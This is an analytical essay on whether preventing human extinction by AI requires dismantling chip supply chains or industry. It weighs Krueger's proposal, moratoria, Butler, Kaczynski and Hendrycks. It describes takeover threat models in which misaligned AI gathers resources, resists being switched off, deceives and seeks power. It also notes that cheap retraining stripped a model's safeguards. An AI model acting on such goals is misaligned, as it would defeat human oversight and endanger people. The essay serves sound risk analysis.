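# Whether Preventing Human Extinction by AI Requires Rolling Back Industry

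## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and that work to make AI safer only postpones this. They conclude that preventing extinction requires dismantling the industry that makes AI possible.

Proposals differ in how much industry they would remove. The AI researcher David Krueger would scrap advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, while Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who became a serial bomber, wanted to end industrial society. Others take the danger just as seriously but think technical research, law or both can reduce it without removing industry.

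### Terms

Extinction risk here means the probability that all humans die through the action or effects of advanced AI. Most published figures measure something broader. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several of these broader estimates. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent.

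The physicist Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, distinguishes catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people from those that would end the species, though he adds that the first kind could lead to the second through war or the collapse of infrastructure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Someone who argues for rolling back industry on the grounds that AI would kill everyone therefore needs evidence about extinction in particular.

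The definition also covers cases where the AI does not turn on its makers. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Nielsen's main example is a doomsday cult that asks a very capable AI system to design a virus.

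Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that it would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. Kraus notes in a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), that they are worried about superintelligence, not today's AI.

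Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Behaviour-shaping, a more modest aim, means training a model by rewarding or penalising what it does, which does not guarantee what goals it has. When a chatbot refuses to help with a biological weapon, training has shaped its replies, but the model may still have the ability to help. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful in producing pandemic agents. Technical safety work covers both alignment and behaviour-shaping, along with the testing, monitoring and containment of AI systems.

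Governance means the laws, treaties, audits and company commitments that constrain how people build and use AI. Its most drastic form is a moratorium, which halts further AI development but leaves existing industry in place. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a moratorium by treaty, under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

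A rollback goes further than a moratorium because it removes equipment as well as forbidding an activity. Compute usually means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. A compute rollback would remove advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, but keep the rest of industry. A full rollback would return the world to pre-industrial or small-scale technology. Someone willing to defy a moratorium could still use existing chips. After a compute rollback, they would first have to rebuild a chip industry, and after a full rollback, they would also have to rebuild the industries on which chip-making depends.

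### How a machine could cause extinction

The best-known account begins with how developers make AI models. Engineers run an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks may also produce one that acts as if it wants something, the way a chess program acts as if it wants to win. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in Kraus's summary, that what it wants could differ from what the engineers intended. They compare this with evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but left humans craving ice cream. More resources and less interference help with almost any goal, so a system with unintended goals would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off. If it were also superintelligent, people might be unable to stop it. It could kill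 them deliberately, for instance by starting a pandemic, or take over the land and energy they need to live. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people argue about AI risk, records 14 versions of this reasoning from 12 speakers. Kraus thinks the reasoning leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would actually win, and what would happen in the world before anyone built one.

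### AI capability in late 2026

The question is pressing because existing systems are improving quickly and developers now use them to build their successors, though human researchers still direct the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the longest software task a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. According to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the figure was about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By May a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of METR's range, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings in November. Anthropic's models'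 scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

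These numbers are less reliable than they look. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, although even 5 hours is 75 times the GPT-4 figure. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the hours refer only to software tasks that a model completes half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends suggest. He finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

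The Anthropic findings also have limits. METR estimated that the true acceleration was between 1.3 and 3 times, and warned that its index relies on tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders cannot verify much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Together, the measures are good evidence of rapid progress on well-defined technical tasks but weak evidence about when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive. The case for rollback does not depend on a date, but a short timetable would leave less time to try alternatives first.

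### Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

The idea of destroying machines before they overtake humanity is much older than computers. On 13 June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in the colony, had written it after taking up Charles Darwin's recent theory of evolution. *Darwin Among the Machines* treated machinery as a new kingdom of life. Butler argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals, and that machines were changing far faster. The small watch had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He believed humans were creating their own successors by giving machines a power of self-regulation, which would do for them what intellect had done for the human race.

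Butler expected people to survive, however, and to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought they would live rather well, because machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He allowed that this dependence might end if machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and he observed that machines already helped to make other machines. He nevertheless called for "war to the death" against every machine and a return to the "primeval condition of the race". To anyone who objected that this was impossible, he replied that the objection proved humans were already enslaved.

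Butler reworked the letter in 1865 for a London paper, then enlarged it again for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as he recalls in the *Preface to the Revised Edition*. The novel's narrator comes upon a country that has abolished most of its machinery. Centuries earlier, a professor had persuaded its people that machines would supplant them. He feared what machines would become, not any that then existed, and thought it safer to stop them early. The people destroyed all machines except those that had been in use for more than 271 years, a cut-off reached through a series of compromises, and outlawed further invention. The change brought years of civil war that, by the narrator's account, halved the population. To win the war, the opponents of machinery used every known improvement in weapons and invented several new ones.

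Butler said he had not meant the theory seriously. In a letter to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project), he called it "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". In the novel he wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends religion by comparison with nature. Some reviewers had taken the chapters for mockery of Darwin, so Samuel Butler had a motive to reassure Darwin, but he told the public much the same. In the *Preface to Second Edition* he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and described the chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name.

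Citing Butler as an early believer in rollback would therefore be a mistake. His intent doesn't determine whether the reasoning is sound, though, and later writers have taken parts of it seriously. Around 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* when he wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Yudkowsky and Soares replace Butler's comparison between machines and animals with an argument about training and goals, and they expect humans to die, whereas he expected them to be domesticated.

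### The argument in five premises

The modern case for rollback is easier to judge as a list of separate premises.

1. The danger persists as long as the industry that makes the machines does. While people can still produce advanced chips and run large data centres, someone can use them to build a lethal system.
2. Technical safety work only delays catastrophe. Alignment, behaviour-shaping, testing, monitoring and containment may prevent particular failures, but one that kills everyone will come eventually.
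3. Governance short of rollback fails as well. Laws, audits and treaties, including a moratorium, will not hold for as long as the danger lasts.
4. A rollback can be carried out and would last. Governments or others could remove the relevant industry everywhere, and nobody would rebuild it.
5. Its costs are smaller than the loss it prevents. Whatever people would suffer by losing the industry, human extinction would be worse, even after allowing for the chance that extinction would not have happened anyway.

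The first three premises are meant to show that nothing less than a rollback would work, and the other two that a rollback is possible and worth the losses it would cause. Someone may accept some of these premises and reject others. Yudkowsky and Soares think that current methods cannot align a superintelligence, but they hope for a treaty, which the third premise rules out. Nielsen argues that much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities without protecting the world from them. His view is close to the second premise, but it doesn't commit him to any position on whether a rollback is feasible. A pessimist could accept every premise except the fourth and conclude that the danger is real and has no remedy.

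The answers may also depend on what would be rolled back. In the first premise, "industry" could mean chip factories or the whole industrial economy, and the costs in the fifth premise would differ enormously between the two. The second and third premises treat safety work and governance separately, but the two might be enough together even if neither would be enough alone. For instance, a treaty might slow development until researchers had solved alignment. Advocates of a rollback have to rule out that combination too to show that a rollback is necessary.

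## How much industry would be rolled back

The mildest way to hold back a dangerous technology is to give up a line of research. Like a moratorium, this leaves the equipment in place, so it isn't a rollback.

| Measure | What goes | What stays | How dangerous AI could still arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up research | Work on a particular technology | All existing industry and published knowledge | Someone does the research in secret |
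| Moratorium | Further AI development | Chips, factories, data centres and existing models | Someone breaks the ban with equipment already in place |
| Compute rollback | Advanced AI chips and the factories that make them | The rest of industry, older computers, copies of existing models | Someone finds methods that need less compute, hides chips or rebuilds a factory |
| Full rollback | Industrial production | Small-scale technology and whatever people remember or have written down | Some later society industrialises again |

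### Measures that leave the equipment in place

The best-known case for giving up research is Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. He thought any shield against these technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies were. He proposed "relinquishment", or limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He did not oppose industry in general and believed the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably. He saw some merit in a passage by Kaczynski about human dependence on machines, but called Kaczynski's bombings criminally insane.

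Joy cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that giving up the new technologies would be harder, because companies were developing them for profit and inspectors would have to check commercial work on an unprecedented scale. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply from the transhumanist movement, which wants to use technology to overcome human limits, called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic".

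Joy also assumed that the new technologies would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. If that were true of AI, closing chip factories would achieve little. Krueger's proposal depends on the opposite assumption, which current evidence supports for the most advanced systems. The Washington think tank CNAS reports in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing power.

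Supporters of a moratorium also rely on the chips, but to enforce a ban. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, from a group that campaigns for an international ban on creating superintelligence, proposes that governments license the use of AI chips and inspect the places that make and house them. Yudkowsky and Soares would also make it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. They defend this limit on their book's website, in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, arguing that a limit set too low would hamper a few interesting projects, while one set too high would kill everyone. Nine of the chips would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect few hobbyists.

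The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a looser arrangement called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040 while registered data centres keep running. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. This estimate assumes that the deal holds. If the deal collapsed, the registered chips would still exist and the race could restart at once.

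### Krueger's proposal

Krueger helped to establish the British government's AI Safety Institute, left it in early 2024 and now runs Evitable, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, as Mattila recounts in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. In 2026 Krueger proposed that governments "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain". He reasoned that AI progress had come to depend on enormous spending on hardware, so governments could stop it by getting rid of the hardware. He offered this as a way to avoid choosing between a future in which governments spy on everyone and one in which terrorists use AI to kill billions with biological weapons.

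The supply chain begins with raw materials. Mines in the Spruce Pine district of North Carolina produce very pure quartz, which goes into the crucibles for melting silicon. Krueger says that most of the high-quality silicon in chips comes from there, which is not quite right. Other companies turn the silicon into wafers, and a chip factory, or fab, uses light to print circuits on them. The most advanced fabs need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, with optics from the German company Zeiss. Krueger regards TSMC, in Taiwan, as effectively the only maker of the most advanced chips. He puts Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind it and the Chinese company SMIC further back. The finished chips mostly end up in data centres, which use so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide.

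PauseAI, whose figures are a year or two old, says TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of modern AI chips and puts the cost of a new fab at $10 billion to $20 billion. CNAS says new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, even while demand is growing exponentially. Rebuilding a dismantled industry would presumably take longer, since a country would have to replace its suppliers too.

Krueger places the main parts of the supply chain in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, but Japan and South Korea belong on the list too. PauseAI points to Japanese companies, which dominate the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits, and to the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the specialised memory that AI chips require. Each extra bottleneck is another place to halt production, but it may also require another government's agreement.

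China is a more serious complication. PauseAI reports that SMIC already makes AI chips with older lithography machines, although many come out defective. Closing ASML and TSMC would therefore leave China with an inferior but working source of AI chips. Krueger does want China in the agreement, and the plan would probably fail without it.

Krueger hopes for a serious international commitment, with ways for countries to check each other's compliance. He thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring in everyone else, and he sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is ahead and racing hardest. Governments could buy out the companies. They could also buy back stray chips, perhaps at well above the market price. A high price would persuade owners who want money to sell, but probably not those who expect the chips to deliver superintelligence.

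Governments might also have to monitor former industry workers to stop anyone from starting again in secret. Krueger says this would be nothing like mass surveillance. He says no single TSMC employee knows how to make an advanced chip, so the authorities could look for teams re-forming. Even so, TSMC alone employs tens of thousands of people, and the monitoring would have no obvious end date.

Krueger warns that the measure becomes less effective the longer governments wait, because chip-making technology spreads, the stock of advanced chips grows and the available models become more capable. Any collection effort will miss some hardware, and the missed hardware will matter more each year. He fears that governments would then either drift into mass surveillance or, after a sudden disaster, start bombing data centres and risk a world war.

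Krueger's warning also counts against his own plan. Plan A would require less of governments than his plan, yet it doesn't expect politicians to take it seriously until 2028 or 2029. If dismantling the industry had to wait at least as long, it would begin from a worse position than the one Krueger describes.

### Where the line would fall

Krueger's proposal doesn't settle whether TSMC would be shut down entirely. A reader who asked him about this assumed it wouldn't be, because Krueger seemed to expect that people would still get new phones and laptops. But Krueger had also talked about shutting mines, which could stop production of anything that needs high-quality silicon. In the proposal, he says only that consumers would lose little if the world reversed a decade of progress in AI hardware, since phones and laptops have barely improved recently. He also concedes that governments might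 need to "cast a broader net" to capture enough compute, and that removing older technology is harder. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also leaves its scope open, since a technical body would decide what counts as an AI chip.

Gaming graphics cards make the definition difficult. They do much the same arithmetic as AI chips, and the best are probably within a factor of ten of an H100. But a single card cannot train a leading model, and large numbers of them work together badly. The blogger Scott Alexander, who defends Plan A in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), says the largest successful training run spread across many sites reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that used AI chips. He cites the plan's estimate that training a leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.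 A compute rollback could therefore let people keep their cards but forbid anyone to assemble thousands of them.

That answer may not last. Plan A would consider taxing or redesigning consumer hardware if production were on course to double. Alexander expects it to double in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Better training methods would also lower the threshold. If they cut the compute required a hundredfold, the same estimate would fall to between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent of the world's devices.

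A data centre built ten years ago falls almost exactly on Krueger's line. It may contain only ordinary processors that run a bank's accounts or a hospital's records, in which case dismantling it would do harm for little gain. Yet age alone doesn't make hardware safe. According to PauseAI, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020. Older and slower chips could do the same work if someone had enough of them and could pay for the electricity. A sensible rule would therefore be based on how much computing a site can do and whether its chips can work together, rather than when it opened.

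A published model file is harder to deal with because it isn't industrial equipment. Anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and it would still run on whatever suitable computers remained. PauseAI suggests that governments could outlaw dangerous software as they outlaw child sexual abuse images, but this would ban information rather than roll back industry. Plan A would stop companies from training new models for open release, but would not include a search for files already in circulation.

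Those files could matter a great deal. In July 2026 Alexander wrote that, if trends held, open models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Both models had raised fears of misuse by hackers. Esvelt's cheap retraining of an open model also suggests that some dangerous uses need very little compute. Krueger's plan would do more to prevent a future superintelligence than to stop people from misusing models they already have.

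Governments could close a factory that makes both phone chips and AI chips and accept the loss of new phones, or they could keep it open and inspect what it makes. Inspection is governance rather than rollback, since it keeps the factory and its ability to switch production back to AI chips. Joy observed that a ban is harder to verify when forbidden work is harder to tell from legitimate work, and here both would happen on the same machines.

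Governments might instead let the factory keep only equipment from a decade ago. Phones of that period used 14- and 16-nanometre chips, several generations behind today's best. But PauseAI notes that the American company Groq has designed AI chips for a 14-nanometre process, so factories set back ten years could still make AI chips, though much worse ones.

### Whether the argument stops at chips

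Each of these cases is a reason for a wider rollback. If leftover AI chips are dangerous, large collections of graphics cards may be too, and so may the older factories that could produce more of either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the reasons for a wider rollback to get stronger. They say the need for enormous computing power "won't last forever", because people could study existing models and use what they learned to invent more efficient methods. The danger would then be more like the one Joy described, which required knowledge but very little equipment.

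Barnett (2023), in *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology*, carried this reasoning to its end as a joke. He posted the piece on the web forum LessWrong on 1 April with the tags "April Fool's" and "Humor". It parodies a magazine article by Yudkowsky that had called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Barnett pretends to find that demand too timid and asks for the destruction of roads, books, hand axes and fire, on the grounds that any exception makes it more likely that people will rebuild civilisation and start training AI again. It is satire, not a proposal. (Krueger opened his own post by assuring readers that it was not an April Fool's joke.)

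One commenter drew a serious point from the parody, which is that if a horrifying outcome outweighs everything else, however improbable it is, there is no limit to how much one should destroy for safety. This is a good objection to anyone who insists on reducing the risk to zero. It is weaker against Krueger, who argues that the risk is large and that people should not take it if they can avoid it by some means that isn't horrible. He can therefore reject a full rollback because it would be horrible.

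A proponent of rollback needs a reason to draw the line in one place rather than another. Undoing "ten years of progress" would be about as arbitrary as the 271-year cut-off in Butler's *Erewhon*, which was settled by haggling. A threshold based on hardware capability is better because the danger depends on what the hardware can do. Governments could allow any equipment that nobody could secretly gather in dangerous quantities. But the threshold would have to fall as AI methods improved, and it might eventually cover ordinary computers.

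Krueger's reasoning suggests a firmer limit, which is to stop a compute rollback where enforcing it would require mass surveillance. He favours removing chips because the industry is concentrated enough for governments to do it without spying on the public. That is true of a few companies, their factories and some very large data centres, but collecting billions of phones and laptops would require the intrusive powers he wants to avoid.

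This limit makes sense for someone who wants to lower the risk or gain time. It can't satisfy someone who accepts the first premise in its broadest form, that the danger lasts as long as people have the industry to build the machines. The chip factories would be gone, but people would still have the mines, power stations, chemical plants and engineering schools that could one day help rebuild them.

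## Whether the danger lies in industrial society itself

The first premise has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form, which is hard to dispute, is that people who keep an advanced industry can still build dangerous machines. The strong form is that competition within industrial society will produce a lethal machine regardless of what anyone intends. If the strong form is true, a compute rollback would remove one dangerous product but not the process that creates such products.

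Theodore Kaczynski gave the best-known argument for the strong form. Between 1978 and 1995 he murdered three people and wounded 23 with bombs, many of which he posted to scientists and people in the technology industries. In 1995 he threatened further killings unless newspapers printed his manifesto, and relatives who recognised his way of arguing went to the police. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen, in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), thinks critics should still examine his ideas, because they are widely known and may attract people if nobody explains what is wrong with them.

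### Competition and collapse

In his 1995 manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski complained mainly about the loss of freedom and dignity. He thought the industrial system might survive, and might even reduce suffering in the end, but only by turning people into "engineered products". He later predicted that industry would destroy nearly all life, in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011), and developed that prediction in his book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016).

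The 2011 essay begins with what Kaczynski calls self-propagating systems, which tend to promote their own survival and spread. They do this by growing in size or power, or by giving rise to new systems that share some of their traits. Examples include animals, beehives, nations, corporations and political parties. A corporation can propagate itself without anyone in it intending that, just as a beehive does without any bee intending it. The systems best suited to surviving and spreading will tend to do so better than the rest. Kaczynski admits that this is a tautology and that he can't prove the propositions he builds on it.

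The most important step in Kaczynski's argument is his claim that, in the short term, selection favours systems that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for what happens later. He imagines small rival kingdoms in a forest. Those that clear the most land can feed the most people, which gives them a military advantage, so they eliminate any kingdom that spares its trees. The reckless kingdoms take over the whole region, the forest disappears and they all collapse. Restraint might have saved them, but a restrained kingdom would not have lasted long enough to benefit.

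He thinks selection also makes systems dependent on the larger system they belong to. A company that spends heavily on preparing for the end of the world economy would lose ground to one that doesn't, so over time most companies would become unable to survive without that economy.

Slow transport and communication once limited how far a group could operate, so a kingdom that ruined itself did little harm on the other side of the world. Both are now fast and worldwide, so a few global powers compete across the whole planet and a failure in one place can spread to the rest. Kaczynski compares this with industrial accidents, which are most likely in complex, tightly linked systems. He expects the competition to alter the climate, the air and the oceans so drastically that perhaps only bacteria, algae and other simple organisms survive. He suggests that this is why astronomers have never detected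 a signal from another civilisation.

Kaczynski doubts that rival powers could all agree to stop, since governments have failed to abolish war or nuclear weapons. Even if they did agree, or if one power defeated the others, he thinks the peace would not last. The world would still be complex and tightly linked, and without an outside enemy the victors' own factions would turn on one another. New rivals would also keep evolving ways to escape control, as drug cartels and hackers do now.

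Kaczynski also considers a better objection, that the cells of a mammal are self-propagating systems too, yet they don't compete destructively unless the animal gets cancer. He answers that this cooperation took hundreds of millions of years and many millions of trials to evolve. There would be only dozens or perhaps hundreds of contenders for global power, he argues, and the world could not survive many failed trials.

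The remedy comes from Kaczynski's manifesto, in which he argued that the bigger the industrial system grows, the more disastrous its breakdown will be, so if it is going to break down, it had better do so soon. He accepted that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world's population cannot feed itself without advanced technology. According to the later essay, only an early collapse would leave any survivors.

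### Where intelligent machines come in

Kaczynski's argument does not depend on AI. His 2011 essay treats machines as one more kind of competitor. He says selection would work the same way if machines replaced people, and he expects the machines to be destroyed in the general collapse.

In the manifesto, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people can. He doesn't guess what the machines would do if they made all their own decisions, but says humanity would be at their mercy. He thinks people would hand over one decision after another because the machines decided better, until society became too complicated for people to run and, he writes, "turning them off would amount to suicide". He doesn't predict a revolt by the machines or a deliberate surrender by people. Bill Joy saw some merit in this passage.

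If people keep control instead, Kaczynski expects that a tiny elite will run the large systems of machines and no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everybody else. A more humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A kind one might look after people like domestic animals, give them hobbies and treat anyone who became dissatisfied.

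These are mostly warnings about power. They don't show that AI would cause human extinction, since Kaczynski refuses to predict how the first case would end and the elite survives in the second. An argument about extinction by AI requires combining the manifesto's machines with the essay's competition. Rivals afraid of falling behind would then build increasingly capable machines and trust them with more and more, even if everyone could see the danger. This is the strongest version of the first premise, though Kaczynski never quite puts it this way.

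### Does competition reward recklessness?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to the 2016 book in a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*. Kaczynski claims that competitors cannot spare the resources to prepare for rare disasters, because doing so would put them at a disadvantage in the short run. Hanson calls this "crazy", since most of the large competing systems we know of do put a lot of resources into preparing for such disasters.

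Hanson is right that the rule has exceptions. The forest kingdoms fall into the trap because a reckless neighbour can conquer a careful one before the trees run out. The careful kingdom can survive if restraint barely weakens it or if the neighbour is slow. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, which is now recovering. It helped that manufacturers could find affordable substitutes. The manifesto, published later, lists ozone damage among the environmental problems whose outcome nobody could know.

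Restraint may require much greater sacrifices with AI. A company that pauses can lose its customers, and a government that pauses may fear that a rival will get a decisive weapon. Companies also prepare best for disasters that have happened before, such as fires and storms, and human extinction has no precedent. A company's losses are limited to what it has, even though it endangers everyone else on Earth. Hanson's objection is therefore only partly right, because competitors will spend something on safety but may well spend too little.

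One of Kaczynski's own premises also weakens his argument. He says there will be too few global powers for selection to make them cooperative. But with so few, selection also can't reliably eliminate the careful ones, and luck and the decisions of particular leaders will matter a great deal. He could answer that today's powers emerged from harsher selection among many smaller rivals. This might explain why they lean towards recklessness, but it wouldn't make recklessness inevitable.

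Moen accepts a more modest version of the argument. He agrees that technological progress is an arms race, in which a group that declines to use a technology gives an advantage to those that adopt it. He also agrees that nobody can foresee where a technology will lead; no one could have known that the printing press would trigger the Reformation. In his view, people who want to control technology have to overcome both their ignorance of its effects and the difficulty of acting together. These problems are serious, but they don't prove that control must fail.

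### Does it end in extinction?

Hanson also appeals to history. Events in different parts of the world have affected one another for centuries, and in that time the world economy has grown enormously and never even halved. Hanson reckons a total collapse would take at least thirty halvings, which would reduce the economy to about a billionth of its size.

The world economy has survived centuries of wars, famines and financial crashes, which is good evidence against the idea that a linked world tends to collapse. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because none existed during that time. Economic output might not give any warning, either. If people gradually handed their decisions to machines that made better ones, output could keep rising until people had lost control altogether.

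Hanson's complaint about testing holds up better. He thinks it should be easy to test Kaczynski's claim on small, complex systems of competitors, and he knows of no test that supports it. This complaint doesn't depend on what AI is like. Researchers could let AI agents compete for resources in simulated economies, link some of those economies more tightly than others, and see whether the careful agents die out. A simulation would prove little about the real world, but it would improve on the essay, where Kaczynski relies on what "intuition tells us" at the crucial step.

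Moen objects that Kaczynski considers only two possible futures for industrial society, one in which humanity is wiped out and one in which nearly everyone lives a managed and pointless life like that in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Moen allows that these might be the most likely outcomes, but says Kaczynski gives no argument for thinking so. He also points out that Kaczynski is sure how industrial society will end, even though he insists in his 2016 book that no society can predict its own behaviour over any considerable span of time.

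Kaczynski concedes in the manifesto that his scenarios don't exhaust the possibilities, and says only that he can imagine no plausible outcome that is more pleasant. But better futures may exist that he failed to imagine, so his argument still fails. Moen contrasts him with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, who also fear that technology could bring catastrophe. Bostrom has warned that AI in particular could wipe out humanity. Yet both believe that technology could give people longer and richer lives, with less disease and violence.

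### Would ending industry be the right remedy?

If the danger comes from the whole world being linked, one could cut the links and keep industry. Hanson suggests that anyone who believed Kaczynski's theory should prefer to divide the world into a dozen or so mostly isolated regions, so that one could collapse without bringing down the others. Kaczynski's theory gives no strong reason to reject this, except that a region that secretly resumed trade might grow richer than its rivals.

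Isolation would be less useful against AI than against a financial crash, which might stop at a closed border. A superintelligence built in one region might spread to the others, and the government that built it might try to conquer them. One helpful side effect of isolation is that a region fully cut off from foreign suppliers might need many years to make its own advanced chips. In that case, the plan would protect people from AI mainly by rolling back compute.

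Moen argues that Kaczynski's remedy is implausible even on Kaczynski's assumptions. Every country would have to join a coordinated shutdown of industry, because any country that kept its industry would gain an advantage over the others. To stop industry from returning, the revolutionaries would presumably also have to get rid of scientific libraries and every computer that held scientific articles. They would have to imprison, brainwash or kill everyone with an advanced scientific education. Kaczynski expects them to use modern technology to win and then give it up, but giving it up would contradict his theory that groups willing to give up an advantage lose.

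Moen doubts that Kaczynski, who was otherwise so pessimistic, expected this to work. He suspects that the conclusion rests on Kaczynski's values, which Kaczynski never states or defends. Kaczynski counts the harms that technology does and gives almost no weight to the harms it prevents. Moen notes that before the Industrial Revolution every country had a standard of living comparable to that of sub-Saharan Africa today, and that average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Kaczynski knew that people were living longer, since he mentions it in the manifesto's opening paragraph, but he didn't think it mattered much.

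Moen's best example is disease. Kaczynski concedes that people in pre-industrial societies were powerless against it, but says they could accept the risk stoically because it was nobody's fault. Moen asks why people in industrial societies can't be stoic about their problems too. Kaczynski worries that modern people depend on power plants that might fail, but not that their ancestors depended on rain that might not come. He objects to oppression by bureaucracies but ignores oppression by tribes. He even dismisses the legal freedom to leave industrial society and live in the wild, as he did, on the grounds that an opportunity loses its value when society grants it.

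Hardly anyone who considered these standards carefully would accept them. By these standards, Moen says, people have nothing to lose by fighting industrial society. He compares them to prisoners in a concentration camp, who should try to escape even if they will probably fail and will suffer in the attempt.

This criticism defeats the argument from freedom and dignity. It weakens the argument from extinction less, because that argument doesn't depend on such strange values. Someone could fully value vaccines and clean water and still prefer an early collapse if the only alternative were the death of everyone. The problem with the argument from extinction is factual, since Kaczynski hasn't shown that extinction is the only alternative to collapse, or that a worldwide shutdown could succeed.

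### Selection among AI systems

Other writers believe that competition favours dangerous AI but don't want to abolish industry. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sets out the argument about competition in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can act on any population, living or not, whose members differ, pass on some of their traits and vary in how successfully they spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions, because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that companies and armed forces find most useful. Hendrycks fears that competition will favour AI agents that deceive people, seek power and promote their own spread, even if nobody intends this.

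In one respect this argument is stronger than Kaczynski's. There are only a few global powers, but there could be millions of AI agents, and developers can copy or replace them in moments, so selection could act on them far faster than on nations. But people choose which agents to copy, at least at first, and breeders have long used that kind of power to make animals tamer. The danger is greatest if businesses reward results without checking how an agent obtained them, or if agents begin to choose their own successors.

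Hendrycks therefore proposes to change which traits selection favors. He recommends designing AI agents' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation. These technical safety and governance measures leave industry in place.

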